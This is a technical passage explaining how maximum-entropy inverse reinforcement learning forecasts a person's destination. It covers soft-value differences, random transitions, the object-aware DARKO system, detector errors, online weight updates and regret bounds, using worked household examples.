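The forecast should compare how much each goal's soft value has risen since the start of the trajectory, rather than how high it is now, because nearby goals have higher soft values whatever the person is doing. Suppose a hallway has a bathroom 2 steps away and a kitchen 10 steps away in the same direction, with one route to each and a cost of 1 per step. After one step towards them, the bathroom's value has risen from −2 to −1 and the kitchen's from −10 to −9. Both have risen by 1, so the forecast should stay at the prior.

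If we compared only the present values, exp(−1) against exp(−9), the bathroom would come out nearly 3,000 times as probable. It would have had the same advantage before she moved. The starting value removes this advantage because Z_g(s_0) is the total weight of all the routes to g. A nearby goal's routes have more total weight, but dividing by Z_g(s_0) makes the route probabilities sum to one for every goal, near or distant.

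People may make more trips to nearby places. That tendency belongs in the prior, which can depend on where the trip starts, as it did in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*. Omitting the starting value from the likelihood would then count nearness twice.

Subtracting the starting value also removes any bonus for arriving. If reaching the kitchen were worth an extra 3, V_k would be higher by 3 at both the start and the present state, so the difference would not change. How much she wants to be in the kitchen can therefore affect the forecast only through the prior.

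The same cancellation applies to a larger family of rewards. Suppose we add 5 to the reward for every metre she walks north and subtract 5 for every metre south. The total reward changes by the same amount for all routes between the same two points, so she has no reason to change her route. If she has walked 10 metres north, the change in soft value is lower by 50 for every goal, so the posterior stays the same. Gleave and Toyer prove that rewards differing in this way always lead to the same choice probabilities. A learning method could return either set of rewards without affecting the forecast, even after the furniture moves.

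### Only the start and the present count

The formula contains no state between s_0 and s_t. If the woman can reach a doorway from the study by two routes, the forecast at the doorway is the same for both. One route may be long and awkward, but that has no bearing on where she goes next.

A detour that returns to its starting state therefore gives no evidence about the goal. In the junction example, suppose she can turn back from J to S for a reward of −1. The path sums now include routes that go back and forth, and the step to J raises the kitchen's probability only to 0.85, because someone going to the bedroom could also step to J and then turn back. If she does go back to S, the kitchen's probability returns to 0.5. The round trip has a total reward of −2 and ends where it began, so its probability is exp(−2), or 0.135, under both goals.

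This can help when the recording has gaps. If the camera fails for a few seconds and the woman reappears at J, we don't know which path she took. Summing over the possible paths multiplies every goal's likelihood by the same factor, so the gap doesn't affect the forecast. The exception is a goal she might have reached during the gap, since her trip would have ended there.

The model can also discard information that a human observer would use. If a woman walks from the study to the kitchen door, looks in, and returns, an observer might guess that she wanted the kettle and found someone else using it. If the state contains only her position, the model's forecast goes back to the prior over goals.

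Anything that should count as evidence about the goal must be part of the state. In Kitani and colleagues' model, the state was a position on the ground, so the forecast could not depend on which way a stationary person was facing. In Rhinehart and Kitani's model, the state also includes held objects, so fetching a mug can change the forecast even if the person returns to where they started. Adding to the state makes the model larger, since each additional yes-or-no fact can double the number of states.

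The rule that only two states matter holds less well when tracking errors make the person's present position uncertain, because earlier observations then help to locate them. Kitani and colleagues' V_u therefore depends on the whole sequence of observations.

The posterior also doesn't show when the model fits badly. Someone who paces between S and J fifty times and then stops at J gets the same forecast as someone who steps there once. The pacing is extremely improbable under both goals, but this is because of the factor exp(R(ξ)), which cancels. To detect a bad fit, a system could also monitor the full log-likelihood, R(ξ) + V_g(s_t) − V_g(s_0), and treat the forecast as unreliable if it is unusually low for every goal.

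### Conditions for the formula

All goals must share one reward function. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) uses a more general model in which each goal has its own reward, r_g. The collected reward then differs between goals and has to stay in the formula:

P(g|ξ) ∝ P(g) exp(R_g(ξ) + V_g(s_t) − V_g(s_0))

Suppose the junction is cold and the woman minds this only on her way to bed, so stepping to J has reward −3 on trips to the bedroom and −1 on trips to the kitchen. In the version without turning back, the correct posterior probability of the kitchen is 0.993. Leaving out R_g(ξ) gives 0.953, because this omits the larger penalty for stepping to J on the way to the bedroom.

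The rewards must also be free of discounting. Discounting later rewards by a factor γ is one way to keep the path sums finite, but the value at the end of one step then no longer cancels with the value at the start of the next. The log-likelihood becomes:

R(ξ) + V_g(s_t) − V_g(s_0) − (1 − γ) Σ V_g(s_i)

The sum runs over every state after the start, so the likelihood again depends on the route. Suppose γ is 0.99, the trajectory has 20 steps, and the soft value along it averages −5 for a near goal and −10 for a far one. The last term then adds 1 to the near goal's log-likelihood and 2 to the far goal's. Leaving it out would make the odds of the far goal too low by a factor of about 2.7.

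Gleave and Toyer restore the cancellation by raising the probability of each choice to the power γ^t, which gives later choices less weight. The result is no longer a proper probability distribution, so it is a poor basis for Bayes' rule. It is safer to sum the log probabilities of the actual steps. Limiting the length of paths causes a similar problem, because each value then depends on how many steps remain, and a round trip uses up some of those steps.

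The method assumes that the person has one goal throughout the trajectory. If the woman sets out for the bedroom and changes her mind at J, no single policy describes both parts of her walk. Comparing her present state with S then mixes evidence about the abandoned goal with evidence about the new one.

The model also assumes that a trip ends when the person reaches the goal. If entering the kitchen counts as reaching it, a woman who has walked through the kitchen and left can't have been going there. The difference in soft values doesn't rule out the kitchen, so a program has to remove it from the possible goals separately.

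Finally, the list of goals must be finite and include the true one. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed goals, so if the true goal is missing, a wrong one can get a high probability. Suppose a linen cupboard is at J. The path sum to the cupboard is exp(−1) from S and 1 from J, so its ratio is 2.718, the same as the kitchen's. With equal priors for all three goals, the kitchen and the cupboard each get 0.488 and the bedroom gets 0.023. Without the cupboard on the list, the kitchen had 0.955. Rhinehart and Kitani report that DARKO forecast wrongly on trips to places it had not yet learned were goals.

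How finely we divide the goals also affects their prior probabilities. Kitani and colleagues used the corners of a parked car's outline as possible goals for people approaching cars. If every corner had the same prior, a car with eight corners in its outline would start with twice the probability of a car with four.

### When chance affects the next state

The derivation assumed that each action has only one possible result. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, notes that the exponential formula for the probability of a path holds only under this assumption. With random transitions, the log probability of a step contains the average soft value of the possible next states, and the next state that actually occurs may have a different value:

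log π_g(a|s) = R(s,a) + E[V_g(s′)] − V_g(s)

We can still telescope the sum by adding and subtracting the value of the state that occurred. The transition probabilities are the same for every goal and cancel in the posterior, which leaves:

P(g|ξ) ∝ P(g) exp(V_g(s_t) − V_g(s_0) + Σ (E[V_g(s′)] − V_g(s′)))

The new sum has one term for each step taken: the average value of the states that could have followed the action, minus the value of the state that did follow. A term is negative when chance left her better placed to reach g than she could have expected, so it removes progress that she didn't choose.

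Suppose a woman must cross a crowded hallway, and the crowd is equally likely to carry her to the left or the right side. Crossing gives a reward of −1. From the left side, going to the kitchen gives a reward of −1 and going to the bedroom gives −3. From the right side, these two rewards are swapped. She ends up on the left.

| | Kitchen | Bedroom |
|---|---|---|
| Soft value before crossing | −3 | −3 |
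| Soft value on the left | −1 | −3 |
| Change | +2 | 0 |
| Correction for chance | −1 | +1 |
| Corrected change | +1 | +1 |

The corrected changes are equal, so the forecast stays at 0.5. That is right, because she made no choice that could reveal her goal. The uncorrected formula counts her luck as evidence of her intention and gives the kitchen a probability of 0.88.

Putting the transition probabilities inside the path sums does not solve the problem. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* writes the destination formula this way, following the 2008 model for random transitions. In the party example, the crowd sends half of the people going to the kitchen to each side. But the formula gives the left side a weight of 0.5 × exp(−1) and the right side 0.5 × exp(−3), so it puts 88 per cent of them on the left, and the posterior is again 0.88. As with the locked garden door,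 the model treats a chance event as something the person can choose.

The 2008 paper states that its approximation assumes randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. This is reasonable for a taxi on a road network, where a turn reliably leads to the next road, but the assumption fails at the party.

Learning the rewards with maximum causal entropy isn't enough either, because the forecast also needs the correction. The values in the table above come from the causal equations, and the uncorrected formula still gave the wrong answer.

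The correction averages zero for every goal, because the actual values average out to the expected ones, so over many walks leaving it out doesn't favour any particular goal. But within a single walk the errors accumulate. In the party example, the error in the log-odds is 2 in one direction or the other. Nine independent errors of that size would typically add up to about 6, enough to turn an even chance into more than 99 per cent.

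The simplest remedy is to keep a running total of log π_g(a|s) for each goal, as in the log-odds formula derived from Bayes' rule. This needs no separate correction, because the policy gives the probabilities of only the woman's own choices. The program has to update the totals at each step, but it has already computed the policies.

With deterministic transitions, the expected and actual next values are the same, so the correction disappears. Rhinehart and Kitani's DARKO has deterministic transitions because it keeps a table of the moves it has observed and assigns one next state to each state and action. It therefore cannot represent chance events, such as a person being jostled or finding a door locked.

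### Computing the values for every goal at once

Each soft value function V_g requires its own backward pass, which starts at the goal and works outwards. This takes a lot of computation if there are many possible goals. Ziebart and colleagues' road map had over 300,000 road segments, and a taxi could stop on almost any of them.

In a deterministic world, we can swap the start and the goal. The formula needs path sums from only two places, s_0 and s_t, though it needs them to every goal. We therefore start at s_0 with a path sum of 1 and work forwards. Writing F(x) for the sum of exp(total reward) over all paths from s_0 to x, we repeatedly apply:

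F(x′) = Σ exp(R(x,a)) F(x)

The sum covers every state x and action a that lead to x′, and s_0 gets an extra 1 for the path with no steps. Once the totals converge, F contains the path sum from s_0 to every state, including every possible goal. A second pass computes the same sums from s_t.

In the one-way junction example, the pass from S gives J a total of exp(−1), or 0.368. The kitchen gets 0.368 × 2 exp(−2) = 0.0996, and the bedroom gets exp(−2) + 0.368 × exp(−4) = 0.1421. A pass from J gives 0.2707 for the kitchen and 0.0183 for the bedroom. These are the four values of Z in the earlier table, and the same two passes would also give the values for any number of other rooms. Kitani and colleagues used this inversion so that the computing time would not depend on the number of goals.

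The forward pass also counts paths that reach a goal g, leave it and return, whereas Z_g includes only paths that end when they first reach g. This difference doesn't affect the forecast if the sums are finite. Each returning path is a path to g that ends on first arrival, followed by a loop from g back to itself, so including these paths multiplies the sum by a factor that depends only on g. The factor is the same for s_0 and s_t, so it cancels in the ratio.

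Whether the inversion saves time depends on the task. A backward pass computes the values for one goal from every state, and the program can reuse them until the weights change. A forward pass computes the values for every goal, but only from one state, so following a walk takes a new pass at each step. If the possible goals are the seven rooms of a home, seven backward passes are enough for any walk. For a taxi that has made 20 moves, 21 forward passes are enough for all 300,000 possible destinations.

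The inversion fails for the causal model when transitions are random. In a deterministic world, the path sum from s to g is an ordinary sum of products that we can compute from either end. With random transitions, V_g(s) averages the logarithms of later sums, and these sums depend on how a person heading for g would respond to each outcome, so we have to start from the goal and run a separate pass for each goal.

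## Why does picking up an object change the forecast?

DARKO's states include held objects, so when the woman picks up a mug from her desk, she enters a different state without changing location. From that state, the kitchen may be easier to reach and the bedroom harder.

### States, actions and rewards in DARKO

Besides held objects, a state in Rhinehart and Kitani's model includes the person's position in three dimensions and the type of place where they last stopped. A program finds the position by building a map from the camera's video and locating the camera within it. The objects and types of place come from fixed lists, which for Home 1 contain nine objects, including a mug, a book and a towel, and seven types of place, such as kitchen, office and exit.

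We can picture this model as many copies of the same floor plan. In one copy the woman's hands are empty, in another she has a mug, and in another she has a mug and a book. Walking moves her around within a copy, and picking something up or putting it down moves her to another copy. Nine objects allow 512 combinations, and each combination needs a copy for each of the seven possible last places, which makes 3,584 copies. DARKO stores only the states it has observed, so the actual model is much smaller.

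The actions are moving to another position, acquiring an object and releasing an object. The reward features repeat the information in the state and the action. They are the three coordinates of the position, plus a yes-or-no feature for each possible last place, each object that can be held, and each way of acquiring or releasing an object. In Home 1 that makes 3 + 7 + 9 + 18 = 37 weights. None of the features describes the surroundings, whereas most of the 40 in Kitani and colleagues' pedestrian model described things like grass, pavement and cars.

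The weight for acquiring a mug applies once, when she takes it, while the weight for holding a mug applies at every step she carries it. The weight for the last place she stopped acts as a fixed penalty per step, because that place stays the same until she stops again. The total reward is the sum of these separate terms, and none of them depends on both the mug and the kitchen, so holding a mug adds the same penalty per step on the way to either room.

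### The mug in Home 1

Rhinehart and Kitani illustrate the effect of picking up an object with two moments from Home 1. Before the person takes a mug, DARKO assigns the bedroom and the kitchen roughly equal probability. Afterwards it assigns a clearly higher probability to the kitchen, where the person then goes. In his doctoral thesis, *Jointly Forecasting and Controlling Behavior by Learning from High-Dimensional Data*, Rhinehart (2019) attributes the confident forecast to the person being in the office and having recently taken a mug. If the person was already in the office at the earlier moment, only the mug can explain the change.

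The forecasts appear as coloured maps without numerical values, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the two rooms are equally probable destinations just before the woman takes the mug, and that taking it has a reward of −1.

| | Kitchen | Bedroom |
|---|---|---|
| Soft value before taking the mug | −4 | −3 |
| Soft value after taking the mug | −3 | −5 |
| Change | +1 | −2 |
| Probability of taking the mug | 1 | 0.05 |

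The last row is exp(reward + change), which is exp(−1 + 1) for the kitchen and exp(−1 − 2) for the bedroom. The kitchen's log-odds rise by 1 + 2 = 3, which multiplies its odds by about 20 and raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.95.

Most of the shift in the forecast comes from a drop in the bedroom's soft value. Taking the mug can raise a soft value by at most 1, the cost of the action, but can lower it by any amount. If the mug made no difference to a trip to the bedroom, the bedroom's value would stay at −3. People going there would then take the mug with probability exp(−1), or 0.37, and the kitchen's probability would rise only to 0.73. It can reach 0.95 only if taking the mug lowers the bedroom's value.

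### Where the link between the mug and the kitchen comes from

Rhinehart and Kitani don't explain how the model learns to associate mugs with kitchens when it has no feature that combines the two. We can infer an explanation from their definitions, but they didn't test it.

The length of the remaining path can have some effect on the forecast. Suppose the woman can reach either room with or without the mug, but can't put it down on the way once she has taken it. Each step has a reward of −1, or −1.5 if she is carrying the mug. If the kitchen is 2 steps away and the bedroom is 6, she takes the mug with probability 0.12 if she is going to the kitchen and 0.02 if she is going to the bedroom. Taking it then raises the probability of the kitchen from 0.5 to 0.87, because the total penalty for carrying the mug grows with distance. But path length alone can't explain why a mug in particular suggests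 the kitchen, since a towel with the same weights would favour the kitchen just as much, and neither object would affect the forecast if the rooms were equally far away.

The definition of a goal can explain why picking up an object changes the forecast. When DARKO detects that the person has stopped, it adds the whole current state to its set of goals, including whatever the person is holding. The hand-made labels for one stretch of video from Home 1 show how this could work. The person arrives at the office, takes a mug, arrives at the kitchen, and then puts the mug down. The goal state from such a trip is therefore "in the kitchen with a mug". If the same person always arrives in the bedroom empty-handed, the bedroom's goal state is "in the bedroom without a mug".

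This is enough to produce the numbers in the table. Suppose both rooms are three steps from the desk and each step has a reward of −1. Taking the mug has a reward of −1, and putting it back has a reward of −2. To reach the kitchen goal, the woman has to take the mug and walk, for a total of −4. Once she has the mug, only the walk remains, for a total of −3. The bedroom goal has a total of −3 while her hands are empty, but −5 after she takes the mug, because she has to put it back before she goes. The soft values also include paths on which she picks the mug up and puts it back several times. These paths raise all four values by about 0.05, so taking the mug still changes the kitchen value by +1 and the bedroom value by −2.

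In this example, the goal states determine which room becomes more likely, and the reward weights determine by how much. The log-odds shift by the total penalty for taking the mug and putting it back. If that penalty were 0.5 instead of 3, the kitchen's probability would rise only to 0.62. The weight for holding the mug on the way to the kitchen would have no effect, because everyone with that goal has to carry it there.

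The association may be fragile because it depends on which goal states the model has recorded. Suppose the woman once went to the kitchen empty-handed, so the model has two goal states there, one with a mug and one without. If the program adds the path sums for both, the probability that a person going to the kitchen takes the mug is 0.31 instead of 1, and the posterior for the kitchen after she takes it falls from 0.95 to 0.86. The drop would be the same whether she had carried a mug to the kitchen twice or two hundred times, because the set of goals doesn't record how often each state was a goal. Frequency could still affect the forecast through the goal prior or the learned weights. Rhinehart and Kitani don't say how they combine several goal states in the same room.

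The table of observed transitions can strengthen the link. DARKO builds its map from moves the person has made, and a move with a mug starts from a different state than the same move without one. Suppose the woman has carried mugs only from the study to the kitchen and has put them down only there. Once she has a mug, the only recorded way to the bedroom goes through the kitchen. If the rewards are −3 for reaching the kitchen, −1 for putting down the mug and −4 for walking to the bedroom, the bedroom's value falls from −3 to about −8, and the kitchen's probability rises to 0.998. If the table contained no route to the bedroom, the kitchen would be certain, even though nothing physically prevents her from carrying a mug to the bedroom.

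It therefore matters whether the program lets her use a hallway with a mug after it has seen her use it only empty-handed. Rhinehart and Kitani don't say whether it does, but they describe the table as a map of the connections between states and suggest that more advanced methods could infer transitions. Inferring them would weaken an association that exists only because of gaps in the table, but not the one that comes from the goal states.

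The state also includes the last place visited, which may narrow the evidence further. A kitchen goal on a trip that began in the study differs from one on a trip that began at the front door. Unless the program merges them, it can learn what a mug means on a trip from the study only from earlier trips that also began there. The dataset has about 40 trajectories per environment on average, so some associations may rest on one or two trips. The participants also followed scripts they had helped write, based on their own ideas about which objects they would use and where they would go. One instruction was to get a snack and a plate in the kitchen and eat at the dining room table. Objects may therefore be more informative in these recordings than in unscripted life.

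### Removing the object features

Beyond the mug example, Rhinehart and Kitani measured how much different reward features helped in all five environments. They compared the full set of features with a state-only version, which had no weights for acquiring or releasing objects, and a position-only version, which had just the three coordinates. They used hand-made labels for actions and goals to keep recognition errors out of the comparison. Each version's score is the average probability it gave to the true goal.

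| Environment | Full set | State only | Position only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home 1 | 0.851 | 0.735 | 0.674 |
| Home 2 | 0.683 | 0.574 | 0.597 |
| Office 1 | 0.700 | 0.581 | 0.605 |
| Office 2 | 0.666 | 0.549 | 0.622 |
| Lab 1 | 0.880 | 0.892 | 0.886 |

The full set did best in both homes and both offices, beating position alone by 0.04 in Office 2 and by up to 0.18 in Home 1. The benefit came mainly from the weights for acquiring and releasing objects, which added 0.11 to 0.12 to the state-only score in each of these four environments.

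Knowing what the person was holding and where they had last stopped did not reliably help without those action weights. The state-only version did worse than position alone in Home 2, Office 1 and Office 2, and averaged slightly lower over the five environments (0.67 against 0.68). One possible reason is that without a separate weight for picking something up, the model can account for objects only through a weight applied at every step they are carried. As in the towel example, such a weight favours near or far goals whatever the object is. Rhinehart and Kitani don't discuss this result.

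In Lab 1, the full feature set did slightly worse than both smaller sets. Rhinehart attributes this to the simple activities there, since the state and the previous goal already predicted the next goal well. A scientist following a procedure may visit the same benches in the same order whatever they are carrying. However, the position-only version still scored 0.886 without a reward feature for the previous goal. Either position was informative enough by itself, or the previous goal still helped because it remained part of the state.

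The experiment removed features from the reward, but it is unclear whether it also removed held objects from the states. If it did not, the position-only version could still distinguish arriving in the kitchen with a mug from arriving without one, and the table would understate how much objects contribute. A cleaner test would also remove objects from the state, the transitions and the goals.

### If the detection may be wrong

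So far, the system has known for certain that the woman took the mug. A real system has only a detector's report. Suppose the detector reports 64 per cent of the mugs that people take, and also reports a mug on 10 per cent of the occasions when nobody took one. In the earlier example, someone going to the kitchen always takes the mug and someone going to the bedroom does so 5 per cent of the time. The probability of a report is then:

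- for the kitchen, 1 × 0.64 = 0.64
- for the bedroom, 0.05 × 0.64 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.127

The odds of the kitchen after a report are 0.64 / 0.127, or about 5, which makes its probability 0.83. A system that treated the report as a fact would calculate odds of 20 and a probability of 0.95. That probability implies an error about one time in 20, but the system would actually be wrong about one time in six.

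False alarms weaken a report as evidence more than missed detections do. Three quarters of the reports on trips to the bedroom are false, because so few of the people going there take a mug. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10 per cent to 1 would raise the odds to about 15, while raising the detection rate from 64 per cent to 90 would raise them only to 6.4. The absence of a report is also weak evidence. With a perfect detector it would rule out the kitchen in this example, but with this one it lowers the kitchen's probability only from 0.5 to 0.29.

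DARKO's recogniser looks for objects near the person's hands, crops that part of the image, and passes it to an image classifier. It was right 64 per cent of the time in Home 1, 63 in Home 2, 66 in Office 1, 56 in Office 2 and 71 in Lab 1. Human annotators had already marked when each action took place, so these figures measure how often the recogniser named the object correctly, unlike the detection rate in the example. Rhinehart and Kitani therefore give no rate for false alarms at moments when the person picked up nothing, and the 10 per cent above is an assumption.

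DARKO updates the state as if every detected action were correct, so a recognition error can persist. If the recogniser mistakes a book for a mug, the model places the woman in the copy of the floor plan where she has a mug, and keeps her there until it detects that she has put a mug down. It also adds her moves to the transition table as moves made with a mug. If recognition errors were independent, a recogniser with 64 per cent accuracy would name an object correctly at both pick-up and put-down only 41 per cent of the time. Rhinehart and Kitani developed a way to give less weight to doubtful goals, but not to doubtful actions.

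Replacing the recognised objects with hand-made labels, while still detecting the goals automatically, raised the average probability of the true goal by 0.11, which gives a rough estimate of the harm from recognition errors. The probability rose by 0.23 in Office 2 and 0.24 in Lab 1, but fell slightly in Office 1. The large gain in Lab 1 is surprising because reward features for objects hadn't helped there. It makes sense if objects affect the forecast through the states, since a misidentified object puts the person in the wrong copy of the floor plan whatever the reward weights are.

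Recognition has improved since 2017, but finding and naming actions in unedited video is still difficult. In the 2026 EPIC-KITCHENS challenge, systems had to find when each action began and ended in video from head-mounted cameras, then name it with one of 97 verbs and one of 300 nouns. The challenge used mean average precision, where a score of 100 means finding every action without ranking any false detection above a true one. In *EgoAction*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) report that the best entry scored 31.98 and their own scored 25.94. Even when a detection had to overlap the true action by only a tenth, the best score was 36.10. This task is much harder than DARKO's, which was to choose among nine known objects at a marked moment, so the scores can't be compared directly.

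Fu and colleagues found that confidence in the noun drops when hands or clutter hide the object, while confidence in the verb drops when the movement is slight or delayed. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video*, a survey by Zamani and Ziaeetabar (2026), concludes that current models identify visible objects more reliably than they interpret actions, and gives "take" and "put" as an example of actions that are hard to tell apart. For a goal forecast, confusing those two could be worse than confusing a mug with a cup, because it would get wrong whether a woman at her desk has just picked up the mug or put it down.

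### Treating the state as hidden

A forecaster can keep several versions of events and weigh them by how well they fit the reports, rather than accept just one. Kitani and colleagues did this for position in 2012. In their hidden-variable Markov decision process, the person knows their own state, but the observer receives only noisy reports u from a tracking program. Likewise, the woman knows whether she is holding the mug, but the system has to estimate this.

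The model gives each possible path a weight that combines its rewards with its fit to the reports:

exp(Σ [θ·f(s_t) + θ_o log P(u_t|s_t)])

P(u_t|s_t) is the probability that the tracker reports u_t when the person is in state s_t. Kitani and colleagues used a bell curve centred on the true position, so a path gets less weight the further it is from the reported positions. Training adjusts θ_o, which controls how strongly the reports affect that weight. Under the ordinary rules of probability θ_o would be 1, and a lower value gives an imprecise tracker less influence. For a bell curve, halving θ_o has the same effect on the paths' relative weights as doubling the assumed variance of the tracker's errors.

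They tested how well this could correct the output of two trackers, giving the program the true start and goal. One tracker reported only confident detections, which left many gaps. Correction reduced its average distance from the true path from 52.1 pixels to 1.4. The other reported a position at every moment but tended to drift away from the person, and its error fell from 19.9 pixels to 5.3. The tracker with gaps ended up more accurate, probably because the model could fill in a missing stretch more easily than it could correct a plausible but wrong one. If the same is true of objects, a recogniser that reports nothing when its confidence is low may be more useful than one that always gives its best guess.

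To apply the method to the mug, we would replace the bell curve with a table of error rates. The model would then allow for both possibilities, that she has the mug and that she does not. With θ_o at 1, a single report gives the same odds as before, about 5. With θ_o at 0.5, the odds fall to 2.4, and at 0 the report has no effect. If the camera later showed clearly that her hands were empty, paths on which she was still carrying the mug would lose most of their weight. Kitani and colleagues included only positions in their states, but suggested that the framework could extend to other kinds of action.

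In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, Shahryari and Doshi (2017) let observations depend on actions as well as states. They wanted to learn a patrolling robot's habits from the sound of its movement. The loudness at one moment indicates how far away the robot is, but the observer needs the change in loudness to tell whether it is approaching. Similarly, one image of a hand around a mug on a desk could show someone picking it up or putting it down, and the observer needs the frames before and after to tell which.

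Their method alternates between estimating how probable each trajectory is, given the current reward weights and the reports, and adjusting the weights to match the average feature totals of those trajectories. There are usually too many trajectories to list, so it draws a random sample. Shahryari and Doshi argue against the simpler approach of reconstructing the single most probable trajectory and learning from that when there is a lot of noise. The same objection applies to DARKO, because it commits to one action at each step.

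A later method, from *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* (2021), handles both noisy and missing observations. In one test, it learned to sort onions where other workers could block the camera's view and the camera could not always distinguish blemished onions from sound ones. It learned more accurately and ran faster than an earlier method designed for blocked views. A head-mounted camera has both problems, since hands often hide the objects they hold and objects leave the picture when the wearer looks away. Using such a method in a home would require measuring the detector's error rates, including how often it reports that someone has picked up a mug when nobody has.

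## Can the system learn new goals while it watches?

DARKO starts with no map, no goals and every reward weight at zero. It records a goal whenever the woman stops, so it can forecast her trips to a place only after she has stopped there once.

### One pass through the loop

For each frame of video, Rhinehart and Kitani's program does the following:

1. It locates the camera on a map that it builds as it goes.
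2. It detects the current action.
3. It adds the state and action to the current episode, which is the trajectory since the last stop, and adds the state to its list of known states.
4. It records in its transition table which state the action led to.
5. It forecasts the goal.
6. It checks whether the wearer has reached a goal.

If she has, the program adds her current state to the set of goals and updates the reward weights from the finished episode. It then starts a new episode, with this place as her previous stop. The loop never removes a goal, so a false one stays in the set.

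DARKO must be given lists of objects and types of place in advance, so it discovers only where they occur and in what combinations. This may be why *First-Person Activity Forecasting from Video with Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rhinehart and Kitani, 2020) no longer includes states in what DARKO discovers.

### Two ways to detect a goal

Rhinehart and Kitani tried two goal detectors. One records a goal when the camera's speed falls below a threshold. The other uses an image classifier that recognises types of place and records a goal when the classifier's average confidence in one type stays above a threshold for 20 frames in a row.

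A detection counted as correct if it fell within a three-second window around a hand-labelled goal. The scene detector also had to identify the right type of place, which made its task harder. The table shows each detector's accuracy and the average probability DARKO assigned to the true goal when it used that detector with hand-labelled actions.

| Environment | Accuracy, stopping | Accuracy, scene | Forecast, stopping | Forecast, scene |
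|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home 1 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.614 | 0.438 |
| Home 2 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.395 | 0.346 |
| Office 1 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.644 | 0.560 |
| Office 2 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.625 | 0.238 |
| Lab 1 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.709 | 0.426 |

The stop detector led to better forecasts than the scene detector in every environment. Rhinehart and Kitani conclude that better goal detection gives better forecasts, but in Home 1 the scene detector was much more accurate and its forecasts were still worse. Perhaps it recognised the kitchen while the person was only walking through it. Rhinehart and Kitani also don't explain how they counted missed goals and false alarms, so the accuracy figures may leave out some errors.

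The stop detector's accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the forecasts in other environments too. The detector was about equally accurate in Home 2 and Office 2, but using it instead of hand-labelled goals lowered the probability of the true goal by 0.29 in Home 2 and by only 0.04 in Office 2.

When the program detects a false stop, it discards the evidence from the person's path so far. In the one-way junction example, stepping to J raised the kitchen's probability to 0.955. If the woman pauses at J to check her phone, the program records J as a goal and starts a new episode there. Her starting state and present state are then the same, so the forecast returns to the prior. In Office 2, false detections split the recordings into more episodes than there were.

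If the program misses her stop in the kitchen and she goes on to the bedroom, it still measures her progress from the study. It then learns from the two trips as if they were one trip to the bedroom with an odd detour through the kitchen.

*WoRD* (Anschel and Keren, 2026), a method for recognising the goals of pedestrians and vehicles, defines goals more cautiously. It groups the endpoints of recorded trajectories and counts a group as a goal only if at least five endpoints lie within 3.5 metres of one of them. This rule prevents a single pause from creating a false goal, but it also means that a real goal appears only after several visits.

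### Updating the weights after each trip

Instead of averaging over all recorded trips, DARKO updates its weights from only the trip that has just ended. The rule, as printed, is:

θ ← proj(θ − λ(f̄ − f̂))

Here f̄ holds the feature totals observed on the trip, f̂ holds the totals expected under the current model, and λ is the step size. The projection, proj, shrinks the weights if their overall length, √(Σθ²), exceeds a limit B.

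With these definitions, the printed update rule has the wrong sign. Suppose the weight on carpet is zero, the model predicts that the woman will cross one patch, and she crosses none. With a step size of 0.5, the printed rule changes the weight to 0 − 0.5 × (0 − 1) = +0.5, which makes carpet attractive because she avoided it. The correct rule adds λ(f̄ − f̂), which gives a weight of −0.5.

The paper's prose defines the symbols the other way round, with f̄ as the expected totals, which makes the minus sign correct. In his thesis, Rhinehart changed the prose to match the algorithm but kept the minus sign. The error is probably only in the printed formula, since a program that moved its weights the wrong way would be unlikely to produce the results Rhinehart and Kitani report.

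### The regret bound

An online learner makes poor predictions at first, so researchers often judge it by its *regret*. This is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed weights, chosen with hindsight:

Regret_t = Σ l_i(θ_i) − min_θ Σ l_i(θ)

Both sums run over t episodes, and θ_i are the weights that the program had during episode i. The loss l_i is the average log-loss, −log π_θ(a|s), over the steps of the episode. Rhinehart and Kitani prove that:

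Regret_t ≤ 2B√(2td)

Here d is the number of features. The total regret can keep growing, but the average per episode is at most 2B√(2d/t), which approaches zero as t grows. Algorithms with this property are called *no-regret*.

The proof has three assumptions. The loss must be convex in the weights, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl, which Rhinehart notes is true when transitions are deterministic. The weights must have length at most B, which the projection ensures. Finally, every entry of f̄ and f̂ must lie between 0 and 1. A standard result for online gradient descent then gives:

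Regret_t ≤ B²/(2λ) + λ Σ ‖f̄ − f̂‖²

The first term is large if the steps are too small to reach good weights, and the second is large if individual trips change the weights too much. Rhinehart and Kitani show that ‖f̄ − f̂‖², the squared length of the error, is at most 4d, so the right-hand side is at most B²/(2λ) + 4λtd. The best step size, λ = B/(2√(2td)), makes both terms equal to B√(2td), which gives a bound of 2B√(2td).

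The bound could be half as large. Each entry of f̄ − f̂ lies between −1 and 1, so its squared length is at most d, and the same argument gives B√(2td).

The assumption that feature totals lie between 0 and 1 is harder to satisfy. Carrying a mug for 20 steps, for example, gives a total of 20. Dividing by the length of the observed trip corrects the observed totals, but the expected totals can still exceed 1 if the model predicts a longer trip. The best step size also depends on the number of trips, t, so choosing it requires knowing t in advance. A step size that shrinks as trips accumulate avoids this requirement and gives a bound that grows at the same rate.

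The bound guarantees very little for a dataset of this size. Home 1 has 37 weights, and each environment has about 40 trips. If B is 1, the average regret could be as high as 2.72, whereas choosing at random among four moves has a loss of 1.39. Guaranteeing an average regret below 0.1 would take 29,600 trips, or about six years at the rate in the recordings. In practice, DARKO's average regret approached zero in all five environments when Rhinehart and Kitani compared it with a batch model trained on all the episodes.

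Low regret doesn't guarantee accurate goal forecasts. The best fixed weights may predict badly, for example if the features leave out what the person cares about. The loss also measures how well the model predicts actions, and most actions reveal little about the goal. Suppose the model predicts 19 steps of a 20-step walk perfectly but gives the turn towards the kitchen a probability of 0.05. The average loss is only 0.15, even though that turn distinguishes a trip to the kitchen from one to the bedroom.

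The loss also doesn't measure how well the system forecasts trips to new goals. The algorithm, as printed, adds the destination to the set of goals before it updates the weights. It therefore computes the loss for a first trip to the balcony with the balcony already in the set, even though the system had to forecast that trip without it.

### Goals that may be false

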